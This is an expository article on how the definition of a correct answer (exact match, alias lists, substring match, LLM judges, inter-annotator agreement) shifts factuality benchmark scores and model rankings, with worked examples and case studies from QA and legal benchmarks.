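# How the definition of a correct answer changes the results of factuality benchmarks

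## How a factuality benchmark turns an answer into a score

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored answers for measuring how often a language model makes true or false statements. The model answers every question, a person or a program compares each answer with the stored one, and the results add up to a percentage. Companies quote these percentages when they release a model. Researchers use them to rank models and to test methods for reducing hallucinations, which are falsehoods that a model presents as fact.

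The percentage depends on more than the model's knowledge. The benchmark's makers also decide which names count as the same answer, how precise an answer must be and what to do when a model declines to answer. For example, these decisions affect how answers to the invented question "Where did the painter Klara Weiss die?" are scored.

### From fact to label

A benchmark's makers start with a fact and write a question from it. Suppose they read in an encyclopedia that the painter Klara Weiss died in Bratislava in 1905, and they ask where she died. If another painter named Klara Weiss died in Graz, a model that answers "Graz" is right about the second painter, and nothing in the question rules her out. A labeller who has the encyclopedia entry will mark the answer wrong, but one who searches the web for the name may well mark it right. Real questions can be just as ambiguous. In *Evaluating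 Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked by hand the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google. One of the questions asks when the next episode of a television series airs, so the right answer depends on when it is asked.

Next, the makers store a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct. Here it is "Bratislava", which also sets a level of precision. "Slovakia" is less precise, and whether it is wrong depends on how specific the answer has to be. A historian would also object to "Slovakia" because the city was in Hungary in 1905. For a question about where an American football game takes place, Kamalloo and colleagues accepted both the stadium and the city.

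Most things can be named in more than one way, so many benchmarks store an accepted-answer set, which contains every string or value that counts as correct for the question. For example, a source from Weiss's lifetime might call Bratislava by its German name, "Pressburg", or its Hungarian name, "Pozsony". These other names for the same entity are called aliases, and knowledge bases such as Wikidata list millions of them. If the makers store only "Bratislava" instead of importing its aliases, the benchmark will mark "Pressburg" wrong even though it is a true answer.

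The benchmark then has to compare the model's answer with the set of accepted answers. The oldest method, exact match, accepts an answer only if it equals a stored string, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and articles. "She died in Bratislava" fails because of the three extra words. Substring match accepts any answer that contains a stored string, so it accepts that sentence, but it also accepts the wrong answer "She left Bratislava in 1890 and died in Vienna".

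The newer method is an LLM judge, a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. A good judge can accept "Pressburg" for "Bratislava", but it can also accept answers that are too imprecise. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models grade answers to trivia questions and sorted the wrong answers by type. GPT-4 Turbo, one of their best judges, rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong entity but only 33.9% of those that gave just part of what the question asked for. If the correct answer were "Bratislava", such a judge would almost always reject "Vienna" but might well accept "Slovakia".

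The benchmark labels each answer based on this comparison, then computes a metric from the labels. Refusals complicate both steps. "I am not sure" does not correctly answer the question about Weiss, but it contains no falsehood either. Under the labelling rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), this exact reply is not a hallucination. A benchmark with only two labels, correct and incorrect, has to count it as an error. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 30. Its accuracy is 50%. For these same answers, its hallucination rate, the share of answers labelled as containing a falsehood, is 20% of all questions, 29% of the 70 it attempted, or 50% of all questions if refusals count as errors.

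### Two kinds of labelling error

A scorer, whether a matching rule or a judge, can go wrong in two directions. A false rejection is a correct answer that the scorer labels wrong or hallucinated, like "Pressburg" under exact match with one stored string. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the scorer labels correct, like the sentence about Vienna under substring match. (Papers on hallucination often call the first a false positive, because for them a hallucination is the positive finding.)

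The effect on a score follows from counting. Let *p* be the model's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct by the criterion the makers intended. Let *r* be the false-rejection rate, the share of correct answers that the scorer rejects, and *a* the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An answer can earn the label "correct" in two ways. It may be right and survive the scorer, which happens for a share *p*(1 − *r*) of all answers, or it may be wrong and slip through, which happens for a share (1 − *p*)*a*. Adding the two gives

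measured accuracy = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same equation using terms from medical testing, where 1 − *r* is the sensitivity and 1 − *a* is the specificity. They then solve it for *p* to calculate *p* from a measured score.

In the equation, wrong answers that the judge accepts raise the measured score by (1 − *p*)*a*, and right answers that it rejects lower the score by *pr*. The two errors cancel only when *p* equals *a*/(*a* + *r*), which is 75% for a judge with *a* = 30% and *r* = 10%, the example that Lee and colleagues use. With this judge, a model that is right half the time scores 60%, and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 87%. The same judge goes from overstating accuracy to understating it as models improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to accept and more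 right ones to reject.

Scorer errors do the most damage in comparisons between models. Suppose a scorer never accepts a wrong answer, so that *a* = 0. Model A is right 70% of the time but verbose, and the scorer rejects 30% of its correct answers because of the extra words. Its score is 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%. Model B is right 60% of the time but answers tersely, and the scorer rejects 5% of its correct answers. Its score is 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. Model A therefore scores eight points lower than Model B, even though its accuracy is ten points higher.

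If the scorer had made errors at the same rates for both models, their order would have held. Subtracting one model's equation from the other's gives a measured gap equal to the true gap times (1 − *r* − *a*). With *r* at 30% for both, the ten-point lead shrinks to seven, and it keeps its sign as long as *r* and *a* add up to less than one, meaning that the scorer is better than chance. Unequal error rates can reverse the order, even when the difference between them isn't extreme. With B's figures unchanged, A falls behind once the scorer rejects more than about 19% of A's correct answers.

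Kamalloo and colleagues found a reversal of this kind. By exact match, a search-based system called EMDR² scored 53.2% on their 301 questions, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was given 64 sample questions with answers, scored 33.9%. After people checked the answers, EMDR² scored 73.1% and InstructGPT 75.8%. The human check only added strings to the accepted-answer sets, so *a* is zero by construction and the false-rejection rates follow from the scores: about 27% for EMDR² and 55% for InstructGPT. InstructGPT's new lead of 2.7 points amounts to eight questions, too few to show that it was really better, but luck is a much less likely explanation for the disappearance of its 19-point deficit.

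LLM judges can have the same fault. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used multiple-choice exam questions, where the answer letter determines whether a response is correct. Fiedler removed the letter and asked a judge, Mistral Large, whether the remaining reasoning was good enough to reach the correct answer. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%, but the judge rated 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's as correct. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, along with more than half of each model's wrong answers. Uneven acceptance can distort ordinary factuality scores in the same way, but a judge that can see a reference answer has an easier job, so the size of this reversal is little evidence of how large the distortion would be there.

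### What agreement between labellers shows

All of this depends on knowing which answers are correct. In practice, people judge this, and they sometimes disagree. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, and a third had to settle them. Papers therefore report how well their annotators agree, usually with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

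Suppose that two people label the same 100 answers.

| | Second labeller: correct | Second labeller: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: correct | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| First labeller: wrong | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers. But each of them says "correct" 85% of the time, so two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would both say "correct" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of answers and both say "wrong" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. Chance agreement is 74.5%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

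κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa (κ) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the answers had split evenly, with 45 in each agreeing cell and 5 in each of the others, the labellers would again agree on 90 of the 100, but chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.80. Kappa depends on how common each label is, so values from benchmarks of different difficulty are not directly comparable. Thakur and colleagues replaced kappa with a related measure, Scott's pi, because kappa has known theoretical problems.

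Raw agreement is the worse guide all the same. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 LLM judges with human labels on MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two responses. A judge with 85% raw agreement there has a κ of about 0.48. (Chance probably does not explain the whole drop, since the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie.)

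Kappa (κ) measures agreement between labellers, corrected for chance, so it can be high even when both labellers apply the wrong rule. For example, if a benchmark is meant to count false statements, but two labellers are told to penalise anything the reference answer does not mention, both will mark the true answer "Bratislava, then part of Hungary" as a hallucination. Their κ may reach 1 even though every such label is wrong for the benchmark's purpose. Valjakka and colleagues make this point about hallucination detection, where some labels record whether the reference supports an answer and others record whether the answer is true. Their two human labellers, who judged whether answers were true, agreed on 271 of 300 (κ = 0.81). When GPT-5.4 judged the same answers from one model under each criterion, its κ with the human labels was 0.31 when the prompt asked about support from the reference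 and 0.78 when it asked about truth.

Consistency can mislead in other ways too. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their own verdicts but strongly favoured responses based on their position on the page. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of LLM judges that grade how AI agents use software tools, the judges agreed with one another on 79.1% of verdicts when they could see the correct answer and on 92.6% when they could not. Kappa also rose, from 0.42 to 0.56. The paper attributes the increase to a prompt that pushed the verdicts together rather than to real consensus. Benchmark makers who relied on agreement alone would therefore have hidden the correct answer from their judges.

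### Levels, rankings and claims that a method works

How much labelling errors matter depends on what someone wants to conclude from the labels. The simplest conclusion is an error rate, such as that a model gets 20% of questions wrong. Labelling errors distort this rate unless they cancel out. If a scorer mislabels 10% of answers, the rate is off by ten percentage points when every mistake is a correct answer marked wrong, but it is accurate when equally many wrong answers are marked correct. The scorer agrees with the true labels 90% of the time in both cases, so the agreement rate can't distinguish them.

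A ranking of models is often more reliable than their scores, because it requires only that the scorer treat all the models alike. Thakur and colleagues compare such a scorer to a strict teacher who marks every pupil down but still ranks the class correctly. In their test, for example, substring match agreed with people on individual answers far less than the best LLM judges did, yet its ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Those models were mostly different sizes and versions of Llama 2 and ranged from weak to strong, which made them easier to rank than models of similar ability would be.

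A judge can also rank two models correctly by chance. On law questions, the judge in Fiedler's study scored Gemma at 72.3% and Qwen at 69.8%, while their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. The gap between the models was almost exactly right only because the judge happened to overstate both accuracies by about 39 points. In mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, the same judge's labels gave Qwen a lead of 4.6 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

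The third kind of conclusion is that a method works, for example that a new prompt reduces false statements or that a detector finds them. Even when the model and the questions stay fixed, many methods change the form of answers, which affects the scorer's error rates. Suppose the verbose model A from the earlier example is instructed to answer briefly. It knows no more than before and is still right 70% of the time, but the scorer now rejects only 5% of its correct answers, so its score rises from 49% to 66.5%. Anyone who reads the score as truthfulness will report a gain of 17.5 points, although the model is right no more often than before. Detectors have a more direct problem, because they are graded against the labels and lose marks when they are right and a label is wrong.

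*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found that the measured difference between two prompts depended on which scorer labelled the responses. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and then received one of several follow-up messages. An automatic scorer found unsupported claims 9.3 percentage points more often after a message that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral request to reconsider. When a separate language model relabelled the same 300 pairs of responses, the difference fell to 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The original scorer's F1 score (a common summary of a classifier's accuracy, with a maximum of 1) was 0.916 over all prompts together, which is excellent by the usual standard. But depending on the prompt, it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of the responses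 that made no unsupported claim, although each of those rates rests on only 20 to 38 responses and a statistical test could not rule out that they were equal. No human labelled the responses, so the 2.3-point figure could also be wrong, but a second relabelling by another company's model gave the same result. Two other comparisons between prompts kept their direction after relabelling, and the size of one barely changed.

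## Accepted-answer lists in Natural Questions and TriviaQA

Natural Questions and TriviaQA are large collections of short factual questions that researchers have long used to compare question-answering systems. Natural Questions takes its accepted answers from text that annotators highlighted on a Wikipedia page. TriviaQA takes them from quiz websites and adds each answer's aliases from Wikipedia. Between 2020 and 2023, three studies scored systems on these or similar questions under a wider definition of a correct answer. Adding aliases raised scores by up to five points. Having people check the answers raised scores by 6 to 59 points and changed which systems ranked first.

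### Highlighted text and quiz answers

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) collected queries of eight or more words that several people had typed into Google. An annotator saw each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results, marked the passage that contained the answer, usually a paragraph, and then highlighted the name or names that answered the question. Five annotators did this for each question in the development and test sets, so a question can have several accepted strings, but all of them come from the same page. One annotator might highlight "Lenin" and another "Chairman Lenin", as Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) note in *What's in a Name?*, but nobody asked them to list "Vladimir Lenin" too. Questions have 1.74 accepted answers on average.

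Annotators also made mistakes. Four experts reviewed a sample of the short answers and judged 51% clearly correct, 33% correct but open to reasonable debate, and 16% wrong, meaning the page gave no convincing evidence for them.

*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) introduced NQ-Open, the version of Natural Questions that most later papers use. NQ-Open keeps only the questions with short answers, drops answers longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words) and leaves out the Wikipedia page. Systems can find the answer anywhere and give it under any name, but the accepted strings still come from the one page that annotators saw.

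Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered about 95,000 questions for *TriviaQA* from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, each with a single answer written by the question's author. About 93% of the answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and for those the benchmark also accepts Wikipedia's aliases. For numbers and free phrases, it lists only the original answer.

The resulting lists hold about 14 names per question but still omit some valid answers. Joshi and colleagues inspected 100 answers from their best system that had been counted as errors. Three were valid answers missing from the list, three were for questions with a wrong reference answer, and 12 were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". The lists can also include wrong names, which can lead to wrong answers being accepted. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) examined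 TriviaQA questions on which LLM judges disagreed and found conflicting aliases in most of the examples. One list, which includes "Sutherland (district)", mixes right names with wrong ones.

Both benchmarks traditionally use exact match after normalisation, which converts text to lowercase and removes punctuation and articles, so "The Guns of Navarone" and "guns of navarone" become the same string. Removing punctuation turns "P-A-D-A-W-A-N." into "padawan", which passes, but it also turns "s-block" into "sblock", which doesn't match "s block". Both cases occurred in the answers that Kamalloo and colleagues checked.

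### Adding aliases from a knowledge base

Si and colleagues measured how much of the problem a longer list of names would solve. They looked up each reference answer in Freebase, a large knowledge base, and added every alias in its entry. For "Sun Life Stadium", the expanded set also contains "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park", "Pro Player Stadium", "Dolphins Stadium" and "Land Shark Stadium". They then scored each answer *s* against the whole set *A*:

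EM(*s*, *A*) = max over all *a* in *A* of EM(*s*, *a*)

EM(*s*, *a*) is 1 if the answer matches the string *a* after normalisation and 0 if it doesn't, and an answer needs to match only one string in the list to be counted as correct. Adding strings to the list can therefore only raise a score, so a higher score doesn't prove that the new scoring is better. Si and colleagues point out that a list of all possible strings would give every system a perfect score.

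They tested a system that searches Wikipedia for passages and copies an answer from them. Besides Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they used SQuAD, whose questions people wrote while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph. For TriviaQA, the main experiment used the benchmark's own Wikipedia aliases rather than Freebase, and a separate run compared the two sources. The last column below is the gain divided by the expanded score, which is the share of accepted answers that needed an alias.

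| Dataset and alias source | Score with original answers (%) | Score with aliases (%) | Gain (points) | Accepted answers that needed an alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Freebase | 34.9 | 36.4 | 1.5 | 4.1% |
| SQuAD, Freebase | 18.9 | 19.6 | 0.7 | 3.6% |
| TriviaQA, Freebase | 49.31 | 51.75 | 2.44 | 4.7% |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 49.9 | 54.7 | 4.8 | 8.8% |

Si and colleagues attribute TriviaQA's larger gain to its answers, most of which are entities and so have aliases. They found aliases for 88% of TriviaQA's answers, compared with 72% in Natural Questions and 32% in SQuAD. But the alias source matters at least as much, because switching from Wikipedia to Freebase halves TriviaQA's gain. The system's accuracy matters too, because aliases can only help when the system's answer is correct, and it gave almost twice as many correct answers on Natural Questions as on SQuAD. With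 Freebase as the source for all three datasets, the share of accepted answers that needed an alias is about 4% or 5% in each.

For each dataset, the researchers checked 50 answers that had changed from wrong to correct. They judged all 50 valid for TriviaQA, 48 for Natural Questions and 47 for SQuAD. One debatable case was the answer "Rufus" to a question about who sang "Tell Me Something Good". The reference answer is "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and Chaka Khan was the band's vocalist.

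This check covers only names that the system gave, so the lists could still contain many bad entries, and a second check suggests that they do. Si and colleagues also used the aliases to find training passages, treating any passage that contained one as evidence for the answer. Of 50 passages added this way for SQuAD, 16 were wrong. For example, one question asks for Everton football club's semi-official nickname, and the reference answer is "the people's club". The alias list adds "Everton F.C.", which names the club but doesn't answer the question.

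The choice of list also affected whether training on these extra passages seemed to help. On TriviaQA, the retrained system gained 0.1 points when scored against the single reference answer and 1.2 points against the alias list. Training on aliases probably led the system to answer with them more often, and those answers are marked wrong if only one name is accepted.

### What people accept

Correct answers can differ from the reference in ways other than using another name. An earlier human check comes from EfficientQA, a 2020 competition for question-answering systems in which some tracks limited systems' storage. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers collected new questions in the style of Natural Questions, with up to five reference answers each, and sent the answers of eight leading systems to human raters. Three raters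 labelled each answer "definitely correct", "possibly correct" (right under some reading of the question) or "definitely incorrect", and at least two had to agree on the final label.

Counting only definitely correct answers, the eight systems scored 6 to 13 points higher than under exact match. Counting possibly correct answers too, they scored 14 to 26 points higher. Two pairs of systems changed places:

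| Track | System | Exact match (%) | Definitely correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Microsoft | 54.0 | 65.8 |
| Unrestricted | Facebook | 53.9 | 67.4 |
| Under 500 MiB | University College London and Facebook | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| Under 500 MiB | NAVER | 32.1 | 42.2 |

The second swap changed the winner of the 500 MiB track. The University College London system looked up the most similar question in a database and returned the stored answer. Since that database included Natural Questions, the system's answers may have followed the annotators' wording more closely, so human raters would have found fewer correct answers that the list had marked wrong. Ambiguous questions do not explain the swap, because NAVER's lead grew from 2.8 points to 7.7 on a subset of about half the questions, none of which the raters had called ambiguous.

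The raters were also an imperfect standard, since they sometimes disagreed with each other. Their agreement (κ) was 0.71 on whether an answer was definitely correct, but 0.53 on whether it was at least possibly correct. For a question asking who has the most Super Bowl rings, three raters gave three different labels to "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is the right answer if "who" means a team.

### Language models against search systems

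EfficientQA's entrants had all trained their systems to give short answers like the ones in the benchmark. By 2023, researchers were also testing general-purpose language models, which tend to answer in sentences. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues introduced in the previous section, ten of the 12 systems searched Wikipedia before answering. The other two were versions of InstructGPT answering from memory, one with 64 sample questions in its prompt and one with none (the "zero-shot" version).

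The table shows six of the systems on the 301 questions, with false-rejection rates calculated from the scores.

| System | Exact match (%) | InstructGPT as judge (%) | Human check (%) | False-rejection rate of exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 82% |
| InstructGPT, 64 sample questions | 33.9 | 67.8 | 75.8 | 55% |
| DPR | 45.9 | 55.1 | 58.8 | 22% |
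| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 | 31% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 68.4 | 71.4 | 26% |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 68.4 | 73.1 | 27% |

Under exact match, language models without search looked far worse at factual questions than systems with it. On all 3,610 NQ-Open test questions, the two versions of InstructGPT scored 14.6% and 29.9%, and the search systems scored between 40.9% and 52.4%. EfficientQA had pointed the same way, since its best baseline without search, a version of Google's T5 language model, scored 28% where the winners scored 54%. (T5 had trained on the task, so the form of its answers probably explains less of its deficit.)

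The human check removed InstructGPT's deficit both with and without sample questions. The version with sample questions rose to first place, as the previous section described. The version without them gained 58.8 points, overtook seven of the ten search systems and tied with R2-D2, which had the best exact-match score on the full test set. Across all 12 systems, the exact-match and human rankings had a correlation of only 0.23 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order). Exact match compared the search systems with one another more fairly because it rejected similar shares of their correct answers, between 22% and 31%.

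Exact match also overstated how much the sample questions helped. Adding them to the prompt raised InstructGPT's accuracy by 21 points under exact match, but by 4.4 points when people checked the answers. Most of the apparent improvement came from showing the model what form an answer should take.

Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted and exact match had rejected. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as a reference answer. This group includes answers that add or drop a word, such as "citizens" for "ordinary citizens" (11.4% of the 493), answers that contain the reference inside a longer explanation (10.1%), and different names for one entity, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" (9.3%).

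Another 20.6% of the failures came from questions with many right answers, only some of which the benchmark stored. In 15.0%, the answer was either more precise or less precise than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". About 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. For example, the stored answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico was "K'iche", a Maya people, when it should have been "Mestizos". A separate, small category covered numbers written in different ways.

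These proportions help explain why Freebase aliases added so little on Natural Questions. An alias list mainly addresses the 9.3% of failures that involve different names. DPR gained 12.9 points from the human check, while Si and colleagues' system, which used DPR's search component, gained 1.5 points from aliases. The two figures come from different question samples, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

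Patterns can cover more of these variations than lists of names. CuratedTREC, an older benchmark, stores its accepted answers as regular expressions, search patterns that can allow for optional words and alternative spellings. On 444 of its questions, scoring with the patterns ranked seven modern systems in the same order as human grading did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. The patterns still understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. As a result, a system from 2002 ranked first under pattern scoring, with 88.1%, while human grading put both versions of InstructGPT two to three points ahead of it.

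These results show that a 40-point gap on a well-known benchmark could come almost entirely from its accepted-answer lists. They don't establish how today's models compare with search systems, because all of the systems tested are now obsolete.

### Language models as graders

Most short-answer evaluations in 2025 and 2026 use an LLM judge that is given the reference answer. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, describes this as standard practice. Many researchers still use the accepted-answer list, but they now put it in the judge's prompt, together with rules about what else to accept.

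Judge prompts differ in which answers they accept. The prompt that Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) use for NQ-Open, TriviaQA and PopQA in *Return or Revise?* allows aliases, abbreviations and other date formats, but gives no credit for broader or narrower answers or for "unsupported elaborations". The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also lists aliases, but it allows extra details that do not change or contradict the answer. It rejects a response that offers several possible answers without choosing one. A response with the right name and an unsupported detail could fail under the first prompt and pass under the second.

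Model judges can raise scores as much as human judges did. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B judged the answers that exact match had rejected. This raised the score of the model Mixtral 8x7B by 81.9 points on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require several texts. The size of the increase doesn't show how many of the newly accepted answers were right.

Early model judges accepted too many wrong answers. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT as a judge, it accepted about 70% of the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed. But 47 of the 86 wrong answers from zero-shot InstructGPT contained claims that the researchers could not trace to a source, and the judge accepted 30 of those. It therefore ranked zero-shot InstructGPT first, although neither exact match nor human evaluators had. GPT-4, as a judge, accepted only nine of the 47.

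More recent checks usually find that judges and people agree on about nine answers in ten. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues had an outside annotator label 960 answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. The annotator agreed with the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, on 93.2% of the model's first answers and 91.6% of its revised ones (κ = 0.86 and 0.83). In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, the judge matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. Agreement is higher when answers are less open to interpretation. On questions with whole-number answers, the judge in *KCSAT-ML* agreed with a fixed matching rule on 99.31% of the responses from which the rule could extract an answer.

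Even a judge that makes no mistakes depends on its reference answers. For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one of the researchers checked GPT-5.4's verdicts on 100 TriviaQA questions and agreed with all but five, where the accepted answers were incomplete. Three other questions had a wrong reference answer. Nearly a decade after the benchmark's release, its stored answers were a larger source of error in this sample than the judge.

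Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient depends on the judge and the task. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, people accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct, some because they were less specific than the reference, and accepted only 3% of those that people considered wrong. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports the opposite tendency for Google's Gemma 2 27B as a judge on HotpotQA. In a check of 100 verdicts, its false-acceptance rate was 4% and its false-rejection rate was 1%.

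Two judges can shift scores in opposite directions on the same benchmark. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of how well models remember facts about a user, compares two judges with human labels on 1,543 questions. POLLUX wrongly rejected 37 answers and wrongly accepted 21, which lowers the score by about one point. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly rejected 11 and wrongly accepted 36, which raises it by 1.6 points.

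A small check of a judge's decisions can miss errors that are rare but add up over a large sample. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models know but rarely state, runs its judge only on answers that fail exact match. The researchers estimated that about 4.5% of the 2,887 answers the judge accepted were wrong, and they found no mistakes among 135 answers it had rejected. But a sample of 135 could contain no mistakes even if the true error rate were 2%. The judge rejected 311,324 answers, so a 2% error rate would mean more than 6,000 false rejections, over twice the number of answers it accepted.

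Many researchers use a second judge as a check, which works only if the two make different mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many language communities, each judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (κ of about 0.8). Yet the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and a second judge cannot reveal those. Agreement with people also varied by community, from a κ of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan, so a judge can be much weaker in some languages than it is on average.

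A second judge can still show which findings depend on the choice of judge. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained models to decide when to revise a first answer after a search, and compared the results with always revising. For one of the three model families, built on GPT-OSS-20B, the gains under the first judge were 0.12 to 0.19 points across three search methods, all statistically significant. Under a second judge, which accepted 2.4 to 2.6 points fewer of the main model's answers, the gains were 0.05 to 0.12 points, and only one remained significant. For the other two families, the gains were between one and three points and were significant under both judges.

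## Legal facts under three matching rules

The studies of Natural Questions measured the effect of aliases and the effect of wordy answers on different systems and questions. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects on the same answers by scoring eight language models on legal facts under three matching rules. The paper also concluded that models hallucinate much less about law than an earlier study had reported, but the two studies' questions were too different for the comparison to support that conclusion.

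### The same answers scored three ways

The researchers collected court cases and laws from Wikipedia's law categories, looked up facts about them in Wikidata and Wikipedia's infoboxes, and turned each fact into a question. The 8,920 questions cover eight relations, such as who wrote a case's majority opinion, who signed a law and which jurisdiction a case or law applies to. All eight models have at most about 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a local computer. One of them, SaulLM, is Mistral-7B with further training on legal texts.

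In the setting that produced the best result, the prompt asked for a concise answer without an explanation, gave five sample questions with answers, and told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Exact match accepted only the correct entity's main name in Wikidata, alias match also accepted its aliases, and substring match accepted any answer that contained one of these names. The table shows precision, the share of attempted answers that each rule marked correct.

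| Model | Exact match (%) | Alias match (%) | Substring match (%) | Questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM | 35.6 | 73.2 | 81.2 | 39.8 |
| Phi-3 | 34.4 | 49.4 | 62.6 | 33.5 |
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 33.6 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.1 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 25.0 | 45.3 | 65.8 | 30.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.8 | 48.4 | 52.4 | 21.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.9 | 40.4 | 47.2 | 83.2 |
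| Mistral-7B | 8.1 | 11.1 | 63.0 | 5.8 |

Mistral-7B came last under exact match and alias match, but third under substring match. Accepting aliases added 3 points to its score, while allowing extra words added 52. For SaulLM, the gains were 38 and 8 points. SaulLM mostly gave short answers that used a different name from the reference answer, whereas Mistral put the name inside a longer reply despite the instruction to be concise. Mistral's answers were the same under all three rules, so its rise came from the change in matching rule.

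As with InstructGPT, adding sample questions to the prompt mainly made Phi-3's answers shorter. When the prompt had no samples and no invitation to decline, Phi-3 scored 0.0% under both exact match and alias match, but 62.3% under substring match. Adding five samples raised its exact-match score to 27.0% and lowered its substring-match score to 57.2%.

In other cases, samples corrected some real errors. Without them, models often named a US state when the stored answer was the whole country, and confused plaintiffs with defendants. El Hamdani and colleagues compared the two prompts on questions a model attempted under both. When the prompts invited models to decline, samples improved substring precision for six of the eight models.

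The researchers also credit legal training with raising precision from Mistral's 63% to SaulLM's 81%. But SaulLM declined 40% of the questions and Mistral 6%. As a share of all questions, SaulLM answered 48.9% correctly and Mistral 59.4%. When the models weren't told they could decline, SaulLM's precision was 62.9% and Mistral's was 60.0%. Most of the 18-point gain therefore comes from SaulLM declining more questions. The higher precision may be useful to a lawyer, but it is not evidence that SaulLM has learned many more legal facts than Mistral.

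### Wrong answers that contain the right string

El Hamdani and colleagues give an example of a false acceptance under substring match. The stored answer to a question about the jurisdiction of *Rummel v. Estelle* is "United States". The reply that the case applies to "the state of Louisiana, United States" is wrong, but it passes because it contains the stored answer.

Because "America" is an alias of the United States, a reply that places a US law in "Argentina, South America" would also pass. Wordy replies tend to repeat the question, and the title of a case usually names both parties. "The plaintiff in *Smith v. Jones* was Jones" names the wrong party but would pass because it contains "Smith".

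The researchers inspected such cases by hand and wrote rules to fix them. They don't report how many answers these rules changed or how many wrong answers still passed, but even a small share of wrong answers could change the ranking. If the same share of each model's answers that passed only under substring match were wrong, Mistral would lose the most, because 52 of its 63 points come from such answers. If that share were about 1%, Mistral would fall from third place to fifth, behind Llama 3 and Phi-3. It would return to last place only if the share were more than a third. Its third place is therefore uncertain, but it probably belongs above last place.

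The jurisdiction relation, which includes the Louisiana example, accounts for 3,155 of the 8,920 questions, or 35%. A model that answered all of these correctly and half of the others would score 68% overall. If most of the cases and laws are American, a model could get many of the jurisdiction questions right by always answering "United States". The paper gives no scores for individual relations, so SaulLM could have scored 81% overall while doing much worse on harder questions, such as who wrote an opinion.

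### The comparison with earlier hallucination rates

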